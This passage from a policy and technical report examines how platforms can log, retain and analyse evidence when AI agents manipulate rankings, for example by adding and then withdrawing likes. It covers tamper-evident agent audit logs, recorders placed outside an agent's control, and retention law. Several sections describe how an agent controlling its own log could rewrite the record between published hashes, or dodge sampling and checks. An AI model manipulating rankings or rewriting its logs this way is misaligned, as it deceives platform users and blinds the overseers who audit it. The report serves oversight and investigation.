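| 42 | 9:59:55 | Page shown | B in slot 1, A in slot 2 |
| 43 | 10:00:00 | Like added | Agent's account, item A |
| 44 | 10:00:05 | Ranking computed | Includes events up to 43; A 101, B 100; A first |
| 45 | 10:00:09 | Page shown | A in slot 1, B in slot 2; from ranking 44 |
| 46 | 10:00:15 | Click | Item A, on page 45 |
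| … | | | |
| 2310 | 11:00:00 | Like removed | Withdraws event 43 |
| 2311 | 11:00:05 | Ranking computed | A 160, B 140; A first |

A table of current values would contain only the last result, with A at 160 points, B at 140 and no like from the agent. It would look as if visitors simply preferred A. The list shows that the order changed between events 41 and 44, and that the like was the only new input. It also links the first click to a page the like had changed.

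Bluesky keeps both kinds of record. Each account has a repository that holds its current public records, according to *AT Sync* (2026), a draft description of the system submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. A removed like is therefore absent from the repository. But the public stream of updates carries a separate event for each deletion, which can identify the deleted version, according to atproto's *Sync*. The event doesn't repeat that version's content, so a researcher also needs the earlier event that created it.

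Another reason to record a reversal in full is that a ranking system may react to it. Twitter's *RETREIVAL SIGNALS*, part of its published code, lists "Tweet Unfavorite" next to "Tweet Favorite" among the inputs for choosing candidate posts. In such a system, adding a like and then removing it may not restore the original inputs.

### One setting, switched on and off

The record of an inside agent's change needs additional fields because one setting can affect every page. Suppose version 8 of a platform's settings leaves a spam filter off. At 10:00 an inside agent switches the filter on, which creates version 9, and at 11:00 the agent switches it off again.

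The restored settings should be labeled version 10, even though they are identical to version 8. If the platform reuses the number 8, pages from before and after the change carry the same label, and someone comparing the two will find no difference.

The platform should also record which users the change applied to and when each server loaded it. Servers may take minutes to pick up new settings, so some pages shown after 11:00 may still have used version 9.

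Most importantly, everything the system produces, including labels, stored lists and trained models, should be tagged with the version that produced it. If the filter marked posts as spam during that hour, an investigator can then find every label made under version 9 and check whether the platform still uses it. A model's record should also state what period its training data covers, because a model trained a week later may have learned from clicks made while the filter was on.

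### How can anyone tell that a log is intact?

A log can lack *integrity*, because someone has altered its entries, or *completeness*, because some entries are missing. A log can have integrity and still be incomplete.

Programmers protect integrity with a *hash chain*. A hash is a checksum, a short string computed from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed logging format, uses hashes as follows:

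1. The recorder writes event 43 and computes its hash.
2. It copies that hash into event 44, computes the hash of event 44, copies that into event 45, and so on.
3. A checker later recomputes every hash and compares it with the copy in the next event.

If someone changes which item the agent liked in event 43, the event's hash no longer matches the copy of it stored in event 44. They could correct the copy, but this would change event 44's hash, so they would have to correct every later event too.

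A hash chain gives little protection against someone who controls the whole log. Sharif puts rebuilding at roughly 0.11 milliseconds per record, so a program could rebuild a million-record chain in under two minutes. Digital signatures help if the agent has no access to the signing key. The other defence is to publish the latest hash regularly somewhere the log's owner can't change it. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but a rewritten log will no longer match it.

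Publishing a hash of the log every hour would be too slow. If the platform published hashes at 10:00 and 11:00, an agent with control of the log could add a like at 10:01, remove it at 10:16 and rewrite the log at 10:20. Both hashes would match the false version. In the first two-item example, 15 minutes was enough to change the order permanently.

Sequence numbers help show whether a log is complete, as they do for journal entries. If the list above runs 41, 42, 44, event 43 is missing, though the gap doesn't show what it was. Someone could close the gap by renumbering the later events, but this would change their hashes, which would conflict with any hashes published after the original event. Deleting the end of a log leaves no gap, so Sharif adds a closing record to each session that includes the number of records.

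A gap in sequence numbers proves that an event was lost only if the system never skips a number. The AT Protocol's numbers "may contain arbitrary gaps", according to atproto's *Event Stream*, and could even be timestamps. Missing updates to a single account's repository are easier to detect because each update refers to the one before it. But if an intermediary service withholds every update from an account, recipients may not notice. Bluesky's simplified stream, Jetstream, omits sequence numbers, and *atproto and bluesky*, a developer guide, warns that Jetstream users cannot tell whether they have missed an event. A researcher who relied on Jetstream to study removed likes could report the removals they received but couldn't claim to have them all.

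None of this detects an action that was never recorded, because only recorded events get a number. The recorder therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't control or avoid it.

### Recording outside the agent's reach

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose such a design for groups of AI agents. They start from the problem that the suspects usually write the record. Their solution is to place recorders at five points where the agents' work has to pass:

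| Recording point | What it might capture about a brief like |
|---|---|
| Calls to the AI model | The instruction to promote item A, and the model's plan |
| Calls to tools | The requests to add the like and later remove it |
| Messages between agents | Another agent's request to support item A |
| Writes to memory | A note to remove the like after an hour |
| Delegation | A handover of the removal to a second agent |

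The recorders are ordinary software, not AI agents, and don't follow instructions in the material they record. They sign their entries with keys held in a protected part of the computer. Each recording channel has its own sequence numbers and hash chain, and its latest hashes go continuously to a public append-only log. This lets companies commit to their records without publishing them.

Before the agents start work, the operator seals and publishes a list of the channels it will record and the known channels it won't. With this list, an investigator can later distinguish evidence that the operator never planned to collect from evidence that has disappeared. The design also stores random seeds, model versions and every tool reply so that runs can be replayed later.

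Sardianos and colleagues call this "an architecture, not a system". They report no trial of it and leave open whether recording at all five points is practical on a busy system. A faithful replay may be impossible if a commercial AI provider changes its model without notice. An effect that travels through an unrecorded channel leaves no visible gap in the record. For instance, if an inside agent could change a like count through a direct database connection, it would bypass the tool recorder.

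The basic principle has some practical support, since AISI reconstructed the GitHub incident from its own transcripts. But HANSARD records only the agents' side. It would show that an agent added and removed a like, but the platform would have to record what the ranking system did with it and what visitors saw.

### Is there a standard format?

Agent logs have no agreed standard. Sharif's format is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that expires after six months unless someone replaces or updates it. The IETF's page for the first version lists it as an individual submission, not backed by any IETF group. That version expired in September 2026, and a second, dated 19 August, expires on 19 February 2027.

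Several other proposals compete with it. Kühlewind and Birkholz's design is also an individual draft. In another, the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the log's operator signs the records so that an agent cannot forge its own history. The IETF declined a request for a meeting session on the subject in July 2026, according to the history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026).

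Sharif's draft still contains useful ideas. It requires every record to state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. A record written beforehand survives even if the agent crashes or loses its connection immediately afterwards. The draft also recommends keeping two copies of the log and comparing them regularly. One is searchable, for daily work, and the other is append-only and run by someone other than the agent's operator.

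Sharif's log has a serious weakness when investigating likes that were later undone. To protect privacy, it stores only a hash of the details that an agent sends to a tool, so it could show that an agent used the "like" tool at 10:00 but not which item the agent liked. An investigator who suspects item A could hash the same request for A and compare the results, but this works only if they know every other detail of the request. Sharif allows operators to keep the full details in a separate system, and an investigation would usually need them.

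When privacy law requires deletion, the draft replaces the record with a *tombstone*, a deletion notice that keeps the record's number, time and original hash. This preserves the chain but not the record's content.

### When a good log isn't enough

A log records what happened, but many decisions depend on what would happen under different conditions. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a log can establish about the latter. The researchers logged 7,200 runs in which an agent carried out computer tasks in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). A second model scored the risk of each step, but nothing blocked the agent.

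They then considered adding a gate that refuses risky steps and lets the agent try something else. They counted a run as harmful if it broke the sandbox's rules, and would approve a gate only if at most 25% of runs were harmful and at least 37% succeeded, allowing for statistical error.

The log shows what the agent did up to the first step that a gate would refuse, but not how the agent would have reacted to the refusal, because none occurred. Zhao and colleagues had saved the sandbox's state before high-risk steps, so they could restore it, refuse the step and let the agent continue. They did this only for the runs that each gate would have interrupted.

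| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the gate would interrupt | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate consistent with the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate after selective reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in a live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The log alone settled neither decision because both ranges included the 25% limit. The reruns led to the same decisions as the live test. Given the log, the reruns needed half as many agent calls as the smallest live test that would have settled both decisions. The researchers calculated the size of that test afterwards.

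An undone like poses a similar problem. The log contains the ranking computed with the like, but the ranking without it was never computed. To reconstruct it, a platform needs the counts, stored lists and models from just before the like, along with the events that followed. The platform has to save all of this without knowing which like will matter, as Zhao and colleagues saved states without knowing which gate they would test.

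One missing field can make a log much less useful. In a separate test of a gate that ends a risky run, researchers could use the full log of 300 runs to guarantee a harm rate of at most 6.4%. When they removed the field showing the step at which harm occurred, they could guarantee only a rate of at most 15.9%, because they could no longer tell whether the harm came before or after the gate would have acted. Similarly, if a platform records that someone added and removed a like but not when the ranking ran, an investigator can't tell whether the ranking ever used the like.

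An investigator also needs version numbers and seeds. The same model with the same inputs and seeds reproduced every run the researchers checked, while a new model reproduced none of 99. In another test, a second agent took over from a first, and the harm rate was 11.5% when run live. Starting the second agent in a clean workspace gave 17.8%. Starting it from the saved handover gave about 11.8%, because the workspace then included the first agent's changes.

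These results come from agents that all belong to one model family and weren't trying to evade oversight. The method's guarantees also assume that the runs don't affect each other. On a social network they do, because one visitor's click changes what the next visitor sees. Replaying a ranking will therefore be harder than replaying a sandbox.

### Finding the entries that matter

A fuller log is also harder to read. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether organising the evidence helps reviewers find decisions that a user should check, using eight language models rather than people as the reviewers.

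In one of three tests, the models read records of real programming sessions up to the point where the user objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data while cleaning up after a session. They had to identify the decision and the evidence for it. The models received either the original record or a version that grouped related entries by what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. On average, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 51% of cases with the original record and 56% with the grouped version. All eight models did better with the grouped version.

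Three of the models did worse on longer records, averaging 67% on the shortest third of the original records and 42% on the longest third. Organising the evidence raised the average on the longest third by 11 points, but almost half of those cases still lacked a correct citation.

An investigator shouldn't assume that a model that points to the right log entry understands what it means. In a test with altered computer code, one model located the changes much better with the organised evidence than with a rival method (0.49 against 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1), but explained them slightly less well (0.16 against 0.18).

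Sun and colleagues also added their method to OpenAI's coding agent Codex for five research tasks. In one, a check of an online service had passed only because the software reused a stored reply. Codex reported this only with the added review, and the same was true of the main problem in each of the other four tasks. Five selected cases can't show how often the review would help. The tests also didn't involve ranking data, where the cause may be a single like among millions.

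### How much storage would this take?

This example assumes a platform with 10 million daily users. Each opens ten pages of 20 items, clicks ten times and adds five likes a day. Users later remove 5% of the likes. The estimate for likes uses 1,000 bytes per record, within Sharif's range of 500 to 2,000. The other record sizes are assumptions.

| Record | Number per day | Bytes each | Storage per day |
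|---|---|---|---|
| Likes added and removed | 52.5 million | 1,000 | 52.5 GB |
| Pages shown | 100 million | 520 | 52 GB |
| Clicks | 100 million | 100 | 10 GB |
| Predictions for every candidate item | 170 billion | 68 | 11.6 TB |

The first three rows come to about 115 gigabytes a day, or 42 terabytes a year before compression, a modest amount for a company of this size. For comparison, Bluesky reported that event numbers had reached about 17.5 billion on a relay that had carried its public activity since autumn 2024. At 1,000 bytes each, that many events would take up 17.5 terabytes, though the true count may be lower because the numbering can have gaps.

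The last row is about a hundred times larger than the others combined. It is based on a system that, like X's, considers 1,700 candidates per page and makes 15 predictions for each. Storing all the predictions would take more than 4,000 terabytes a year, and the data behind them would take more still. A platform could instead save the model, settings and counts at regular intervals, keep every event in between, and recompute a ranking when an investigator needs it. This takes much less storage, but it works only if the records of versions and seeds are complete.

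Sampling is the other way to save space, but it works less well for records that have to be paired, such as a like and its removal. If a platform keeps a random 1% of all events, it has a 1% chance of keeping either one, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of keeping both. Keeping everything done by 1% of accounts would preserve the pairs but miss the other 99% of accounts, and an agent that learned which accounts were in the sample could use others. Likes and their removals take up so little space that there is little reason to sample them.

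Page views are better suited to sampling, because an investigator usually wants to know how many people saw an item and in which position. If 6,000 people saw item A during the hour, a 1% sample would contain about 60 of those views, enough for a rough estimate. But if the agent's change affected only 300 views, the sample would contain about three, with a 5% chance of containing none. A platform could reduce this risk by keeping every page view for a short time and sampling only the older ones, provided someone notices the problem while the full record still exists.

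## How long should the evidence be kept, and by whom?

A full record helps only if it still exists when someone looks for it, so evidence should last at least as long as it takes for a harmful effect to appear and for someone to investigate it. But a platform has to choose its deletion dates before anyone knows how long that will be.

Suppose an agent adds likes to item A for an hour, and A permanently takes the top slot from item B.

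| Day | What happens | Records kept for 30 days | Records kept for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent adds and removes the likes | Available | Available |
| 30 | B's seller notices a drop in the monthly sales figures | About to expire | Available |
| 45 | The seller complains to the platform | Gone | Available |
| 80 | A regulator orders the platform to preserve its records | Gone | Frozen |
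| 400 | The regulator finishes its investigation | Gone | Still frozen |

The investigation ended on day 400, but the retention period only had to cover the first 80 days, because the order then stopped the records from being deleted. A retention period has to last until someone notices the harm and someone with authority orders the records kept. It has to cover the whole investigation only if nobody can give such an order.

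Some delays are much longer. The fake trends on Twitter began by June 2015, and researchers reported them in July 2019. People would not accept records of every like being kept long enough to cover a four-year delay.

The retention period should start when an action's effects end. Suppose an inside agent switches a setting on in January and off in March, and the platform deletes each record after six months. From July to September, only the record of switching it off remains. The platform should instead keep both records for six months from the March reversal. If a model was trained on data produced under that setting, the six months should start when the platform retires the model.

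### The AI Act's six months

The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum retention period of six months for logs from systems it classes as high-risk, which probably excludes most ranking systems. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help to identify risks and major modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A log might therefore satisfy the article without showing which version of a ranking produced a page.

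Article 19 requires a system's provider, the company that develops it or markets it under its own name, to keep these logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

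Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a shop's product ranking generally is not. The entry that comes closest to covering social networks is for systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election". Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, the intention matters more than the effect. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives recommenders that target political advertising as an example of what the entry covers. But according to *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) by EPD, a group that promotes democracy, the draft excludes general recommenders that also show political content, even though the Commission accepts that they can influence opinions. EPD wants the final version to cover recommenders tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. The Commission expects to adopt the final version by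 the end of 2026.

The agent itself may also fall outside the duty. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most AI agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. Even an agent built to win votes for a candidate might not count as high-risk, because the election entry leaves out systems whose output people are not directly exposed to. If the agent only adds likes, its maker could argue that voters see only the ranking, not the likes.

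None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and elections, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For most systems already on the market by then, the duties will apply only if their design changes significantly.

The same amendment gives the Commission's AI Office supervision of AI systems built into very large online platforms. The office can order an operator to keep data needed to check compliance with the Act, and it can impose fines up to five years after an infringement. A log deleted after six months would be unavailable for the last four and a half of those years, unless the office had ordered the operator to keep it.

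### Freezing records after an election

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is more useful for rankings, because it covers platforms regardless of what their ranking systems are for. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must give regulators the data they need to check compliance, and must explain how their recommenders work if asked. Approved researchers can request data too, but a platform that doesn't have the data can ask for the request to be changed. The DSA requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years, but sets no minimum for records of likes or page views.

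It does let the Commission order a platform to stop deleting data. The Commission used this power after Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Georgescu had allegedly campaigned without any funding, but according to OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania’s Cancelled Presidential Elections*, Romanian investigators found over €1 million of undeclared endorsements channelled through TikTok.

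On 5 December 2024 the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data about risks to elections and public debate in the EU (European Commission, *Commission, online platforms and civil society increase monitoring during Romanian elections*, 2024). The Commission later specified that the order covered national elections from 24 November 2024 to 31 March 2025. The order also covered internal documents on "the design and functioning" of TikTok's recommender (The Irish Times, *TikTok’s annus horribilis of 2024 creates problems for Ireland*, 2024). Those documents could matter if someone inside the company had changed the ranking.

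The next day, Romania's constitutional court annulled the election. Later that month the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had failed to address the risk of interference. Romania held a new election in May 2025.

The Commission acted quickly, within 11 days of the vote. But if a platform kept records of withdrawn likes for only a week, an order on 5 December would come too late to save any from before 28 November, including all those from the first-round campaign.

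Preservation orders can also cover future records. In January 2025 the Commission told X to preserve internal documents about future changes to its recommender until the end of that year. Such an order avoids the problem of expired records, provided the platform documents its changes.

### The case for deleting quickly

People who delete something usually expect it to be gone. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it and gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. Platforms have passed this expectation on to their customers. Twitter required business customers to erase deleted posts within 24 hours, and a customer who complied would have destroyed the text of the posts behind the fake trends.

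A withdrawn like can be more sensitive than one left in place. Someone might like a post from a gay rights group, then remove the like after remembering that their family can see it. A permanent log would keep both the like and its removal, and that record could come out in a data breach, a divorce or a police request. People who know that deletion only hides things from other users may also stop expressing themselves, and restricting access to the log later would not undo that.

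Another reason to delete the records is that so few of them would reveal manipulation. In the earlier storage example, users removed 2.5 million likes a day. If one in a million of those came from a manipulative agent, the platform would store 2.5 million records a day, nearly all of them of ordinary people changing their minds, to catch two or three cases.

In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a similar arrangement, a directive that required telecoms companies to keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The court objected partly because the directive covered people with no link to any crime. Although that case concerned phone and internet records, a law that made platforms store every withdrawn like would invite the same objection. Later judgments allowed targeted retention and the quick freezing of existing data.

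This is a strong argument against keeping records of users' actions for years, but a weak one against keeping records of an inside agent's actions. No user has a privacy interest in how much weight the platform gave a like at 10:15, so a platform could keep a record of every change to its settings, labelling instructions and models for five years with little effect on anyone's privacy. That would match the period in which the AI Office can impose fines.

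Withdrawn likes need a shorter limit. Six months would cover both the 80 days in the example and the two months for which products with fake reviews kept their better position on Amazon. This limit is a judgement, because there seems to be no good measurement of how long manipulation usually goes unnoticed.

### What can a partial record prove?

Several compromises keep part of the evidence, or keep all of it for fewer cases.

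| Compromise | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| A deletion notice without the content | That an account removed something at a given time, and that others did so together | What a deleted post said, or whether it affected a ranking |
| A checksum kept longer than the content | That a surviving copy is genuine | What the content was, if no copy survives |
| A sealed record, opened only with authorisation | Whatever the full log could prove | Anything the log left out |
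| Preservation after an alarm | Whatever the platform still held when the alarm went off | Anything already deleted, and any case the alarm missed |

Deletion notices work better for posts than for likes. A notice about a deleted post can leave out the text, which is usually the sensitive part. A like contains little besides who liked what, so a notice that names both the account and the item protects nobody's privacy. But if the notice leaves out the item, an investigator can't tell who benefited.

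Checksums have a similar weakness. The guessing method that could help an investigator identify a liked item could also expose the user who liked it. Someone who knew the item and the format of the record could compute the checksum for each of 10 million accounts in seconds and see which one matched the stored checksum. Mixing a secret key into the calculation stops outsiders from doing this, but not whoever holds the key.

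Sealing the records keeps all the evidence but requires trust in the people who can open them. A platform could encrypt the records and split the key with an outside body, so that neither could read them alone. A US court case shows that sealed storage is possible on a very large scale. In May 2025, a judge hearing The New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have erased within 30 days, including ones that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI stored these conversations separately and let only a small legal and security team access them. The duty to keep new ones ended that September. But millions of people had lost the ability to erase their conversations because of a dispute that had nothing to do with them, and a sealed archive of withdrawn likes would attract similar demands.

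Alarms are the most promising compromise, if they go off early enough. An alarm triggered by a complaint would have gone off on day 45 in the example, too late for 30-day records. The reversal is a better trigger. When someone removes a like, the platform can check whether a ranking used it and whether the item moved up while the like was in place. If so, the platform can freeze the surrounding records while it still has all of them. If the check picked out one removal in a thousand, the platform would freeze the records for 2,500 removals a day and let the rest expire.

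The check has to look at removals together. If ten accounts each add one like to item A, perhaps no single like moves it, and ten separate checks would find nothing. An agent could also spread its removals over several weeks, so the platform would need to keep at least the notices for that long.

### Who should hold the records?

No single organisation sees the whole sequence from the agent's instruction to the visitors' response.

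| Custodian | What it usually has | What it usually lacks | Why not rely on it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's developer | The model version and the agent's steps | Changes in the ranking | The agent's fault may be the developer's fault |
| The deployer | The instruction and any human approval | The model's internal records, and the ranking | It may have ordered the manipulation |
| The platform | The like, its removal, the rankings and the page views | The reason for the like | It may not want to admit that its ranking was manipulated |
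| An independent body | Whatever the others send | Whatever they withhold | It is costly, and a tempting target for thieves |

The developer may be two companies, one building the agent on the other's model, and the two can have separate legal duties (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what model makers, system makers and deployers know. As written, the AI Act does little to close these gaps, because each company has to keep only the logs under its own control. The Act's logging duty for an agent doesn't apply to a platform where someone else's agent adds a like, because the platform is neither the agent's provider nor its deployer.

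An outside custodian is most valuable when the agent operates inside the platform, because the platform then holds nearly all the evidence and has the strongest motive not to keep it.

An investigator can reconstruct the whole sequence only until the shortest retention period ends. If the developer keeps its logs for 30 days, the deployer for six months and the platform for a year, after a month an investigator can show that the like moved item A but not what the agent was trying to do. A common minimum retention period would help more than a longer period at any one company. A written policy may not be enough. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

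An independent body could hold checksums of the logs and half of the key to the sealed records instead of a full copy, and send a freeze notice to every custodian at once when an alarm goes off. This would cost far less than a central archive like the one for US share trading, and a thief would get little from it. The body would still depend on the custodians to record events honestly.

EU law doesn't yet provide for such a joint freeze. A DSA order to a platform does not bind the developer of an outside agent. The AI Office can issue its own retention order if the agent's developer also built the underlying model, but national authorities supervise most other agents. Combining the evidence may be harder still. Under the EU's 2026 amendment, the AI Office may use what it collects with its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. Its preamble adds that information obtained under either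 the AI Act or the DSA can be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. So the Commission could have an agent's log under one law and a platform's exposure log under the other, and still need a company's permission to use them together.

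## How much of the present ranking is due to the removed action?

Good records can show that an agent added likes to item A, that A rose while the likes were in place, and that the agent then removed them. But A might have risen anyway, so the records can't show how much of its present position is due to the likes. An investigator has to estimate this *but-for effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action.

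### Defining the but-for effect

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses notation written for comparing two algorithms, but it also suits this problem. In the paper's model, an outcome depends on what the system does to a user now and on the data the system has learned from so far.

For the brief likes, let $Y_t(a, d)$ be the number of clicks A gets in hour $t$. Here $a$ is 1 while the agent's likes stand and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is everything the platform has stored, such as counts, cached lists and model parameters. Let $d_t^1$ be the stored data in the history where the agent acted, and $d_t^0$ the data in a history where it never did. While the likes stand, the but-for effect in hour $t$ is

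$$Y_t(1, d_t^1) - Y_t(0, d_t^0).$$

After the agent removes them, it is

$$Y_t(0, d_t^1) - Y_t(0, d_t^0).$$

Removing the likes turns the 1 into a 0, but it doesn't turn $d_t^1$ into $d_t^0$. In the two-item example, A gets 60 clicks an hour, instead of 40, both before and after the removal, so the effect is 20 clicks an hour, or 200 over ten hours.

The investigator also has to specify whether the outcome is A's score or its rank. After ten hours A has 700 points, and 200 of them, or 29%, are due to the likes. But A's first place is due entirely to the likes, since without them A would be second.

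Nobody can observe $d_t^0$, because the agent did act. Every method of estimating the effect therefore uses a substitute for that missing history.

### Why do simple comparisons mislead?

The obvious substitute is an item or user that the agent didn't act on, but on a platform the agent's action often affects those too.

Items compete for the same slots, so likes that move A up can also move B down. Suppose B ranked first before the likes, with 60 clicks an hour to A's 40, and the figures were reversed afterwards. A gained 20 clicks an hour and B lost 20. An investigator who assumes that A would also have lost 20 without the likes will estimate their effect at 40 clicks an hour, twice the true figure.

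Comparing groups of users can understate the effect of an agent's action if the platform pools their clicks. Suppose the platform ignores the agent's likes when it ranks items for a random 10% of visitors, but counts everyone's clicks together. The other 90% see A first and click on it more. After about 19 minutes, those clicks put A ahead of B for the 10% as well, and from then on both groups see the same page. Scaled up to the whole audience, the comparison gives about 6 extra clicks instead of 200.

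Holding back half the visitors doesn't help, because it prevents the effect the experiment was supposed to measure. The two groups' clicks cancel out, A never catches up, and B returns to the top as soon as the agent removes the likes.

Brennan and colleagues found signs of such a leak on a large commercial recommender. The platform boosted recently published content in some countries but not in others. Among countries without the boost, users engaged more with new content in those where viewing overlapped more with the boosted countries. This is a correlation, and the researchers don't present it as rigorous proof.

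Shared data can even make the worse of two algorithms look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that this can happen when one algorithm sticks too closely to items already found to be popular. On its own it would miss better items, but in a shared experiment it learns about them from the other algorithm's trials without having to run those trials itself. An investigator who uses such a test to judge an inside agent's change of algorithm could get the direction of the effect wrong.

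### Three answers for the same likes

An investigator with the full log of the two-item example could calculate the effect in three ways.

| Method | What it assumes | Extra clicks for A after ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count the agent's likes that remain | Only the likes themselves matter | 0 |
| Remove the likes and recompute the ranking, keeping the recorded clicks | Visitors would have clicked the same items in any order | About 5 |
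| Remove the likes and recompute both the ranking and the clicks | The top slot gets 60 clicks an hour and the other 40 | 200 |

The middle method keeps most of the error. Without the likes, B starts ahead, but the recorded clicks still favour A, which passes B after 15 minutes. The recomputed ranking therefore differs from the real one only during those 15 minutes, when the top slot brought 5 more clicks. The method counts the other clicks as independent evidence that people liked A, although visitors made many of them because A was on top.

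Recomputing the clicks as well corrects this, but requires a *click model*, a rule for how many clicks an item would get in each position.

### How much depends on the click model?

A got 60% of the clicks while it was in the top slot. That could be because of the slot, because A was the more attractive item, or both. Each row below exactly fits the ten-hour record. The calculations assume that the page always gets 100 clicks an hour.

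| Advantage of the top slot | Appeal of A compared with B | A's hourly clicks from the lower slot | Extra clicks due to the likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Equal | 40 | 200 |
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 47 | 130 |
| 1.2 times | 1.25 times | 51 | 22 |
| None | 1.5 times | 60 | 0 |

The estimate falls sharply between the second and third rows. With a slot advantage of 1.2, A gets slightly more clicks than B even when ranked below it, so it would take the top slot after about two and a half hours without the likes; the likes only make this happen sooner.

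*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyses the general problem. In its models, the probability of a click depends on the sum of a position effect and the item's appeal. If each item has appeared in only one position, an analyst can raise a position's effect and lower the appeal of the items shown there by the same amount without changing any predicted click probability, so infinitely many combinations of the two fit the data equally well.

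Observing the same item in more than one position solves this. Not every item has to appear in every position, as long as items that moved connect all the positions. In the two-item example, the agent's interference moved A from the lower slot to the top one. If the exposure log shows that A got 40 clicks per hour before the move, only the first row fits. This assumes that nothing else, such as the time of day or the kind of visitor, changed at the same time.

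Hager and colleagues also show that the effect of position can be estimated by comparing similar items in different positions, instead of the same item as it moves. But their simulations recovered the true effect only when the click model had the right form. When the model left out information that the ranking used, the estimates were wrong, and the error was larger the less random the ranking was. A model based on position alone would also fail to account for visitors who clicked because they saw a higher like count, as many did in Muchnik's experiment.

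### Holding back a random group

A platform can stop the leak between groups by separating their data. If each group's ranking counted only that group's clicks, B would stay on top for the held-back 10%, and the comparison would give the correct answer, 200. Brennan and colleagues tested this design and two others in simulations.

| Design | How it limits the leak | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
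| Separate data | Each group's ranking learns only from that group | A small group provides less data, so its recommendations get worse for that reason alone |
| Whole clusters, such as countries | People with similar viewing habits mostly end up in the same group | Different clusters still share some items |
| Separate users and items | Each group sees only its own part of the catalogue | A smaller catalogue also makes recommendations worse |

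Another option is a switchback, in which a platform switches everyone between two settings at intervals. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) describes it as useful when a change affects shared data over time. Analysts normally try to remove carryover, the effects that continue from one period into the next. For an action that has been undone, carryover is the effect being studied, so a period just after the action is not a clean baseline.

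All of these designs have to be running before the agent acts. They also measure the average effect of many similar actions, so they can't establish what effect a particular like had.

Unusually relevant evidence of this kind comes from a Chinese short-video platform that ran a week-long campaign in April and May 2022, showing clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared, so it affected at most about one in 400 of that day's recommendations.

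Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign backfired, and its effect outlasted it:

- Use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. was 13.8% higher in the campaign week and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.
- Total use was about 1% higher for six weeks and then indistinguishable from normal.
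- Over those eight weeks, gaming videos took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than they otherwise would have.

This resembles an inside agent raising a ranking weight and then restoring it. Luo and colleagues argue that users' responses to the clips gave the recommender more data about their tastes. Recommendations shifted most towards subjects that celebrity fans already watched, which supports this explanation. The researchers can't fully rule out that the clips also worked as advertising for the app.

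About 18% of the boosted group received a clip, compared with 2% of the others. If the clips account for the whole difference in night-time use between the groups, a single clip nearly doubled that use among the people who received one because of the boost. That effect is surprisingly large, and it would be easier to believe if a second experiment found it too.

The groups also shared a recommender, so some of what it learned from boosted users probably affected the other users' recommendations. This would make the groups more alike, which is why Luo and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds.

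### Reweighting by logged probabilities

If a ranking is partly random, its log already contains a small experiment. Suppose that after the agent removed its likes, the platform put A first with probability 0.9 and B first with probability 0.1, and logged those probabilities. Over the next 1,000 page views, each with one click, B was first 100 times, and A got 40 of those clicks. Dividing 40 by 0.1 gives an estimate of 400 clicks for A if B had always been first. A was first on the other 900 pages and got 540 clicks there, and dividing 540 by 0.9 gives an estimate of 600 if A had always been first. Putting A first instead of B therefore gains A an estimated 200 clicks per 1,000 page views.

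Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, give the general formula, known as inverse propensity scoring. In simplified notation, it is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(R_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(R_i \mid x_i)}\,y_i,$$

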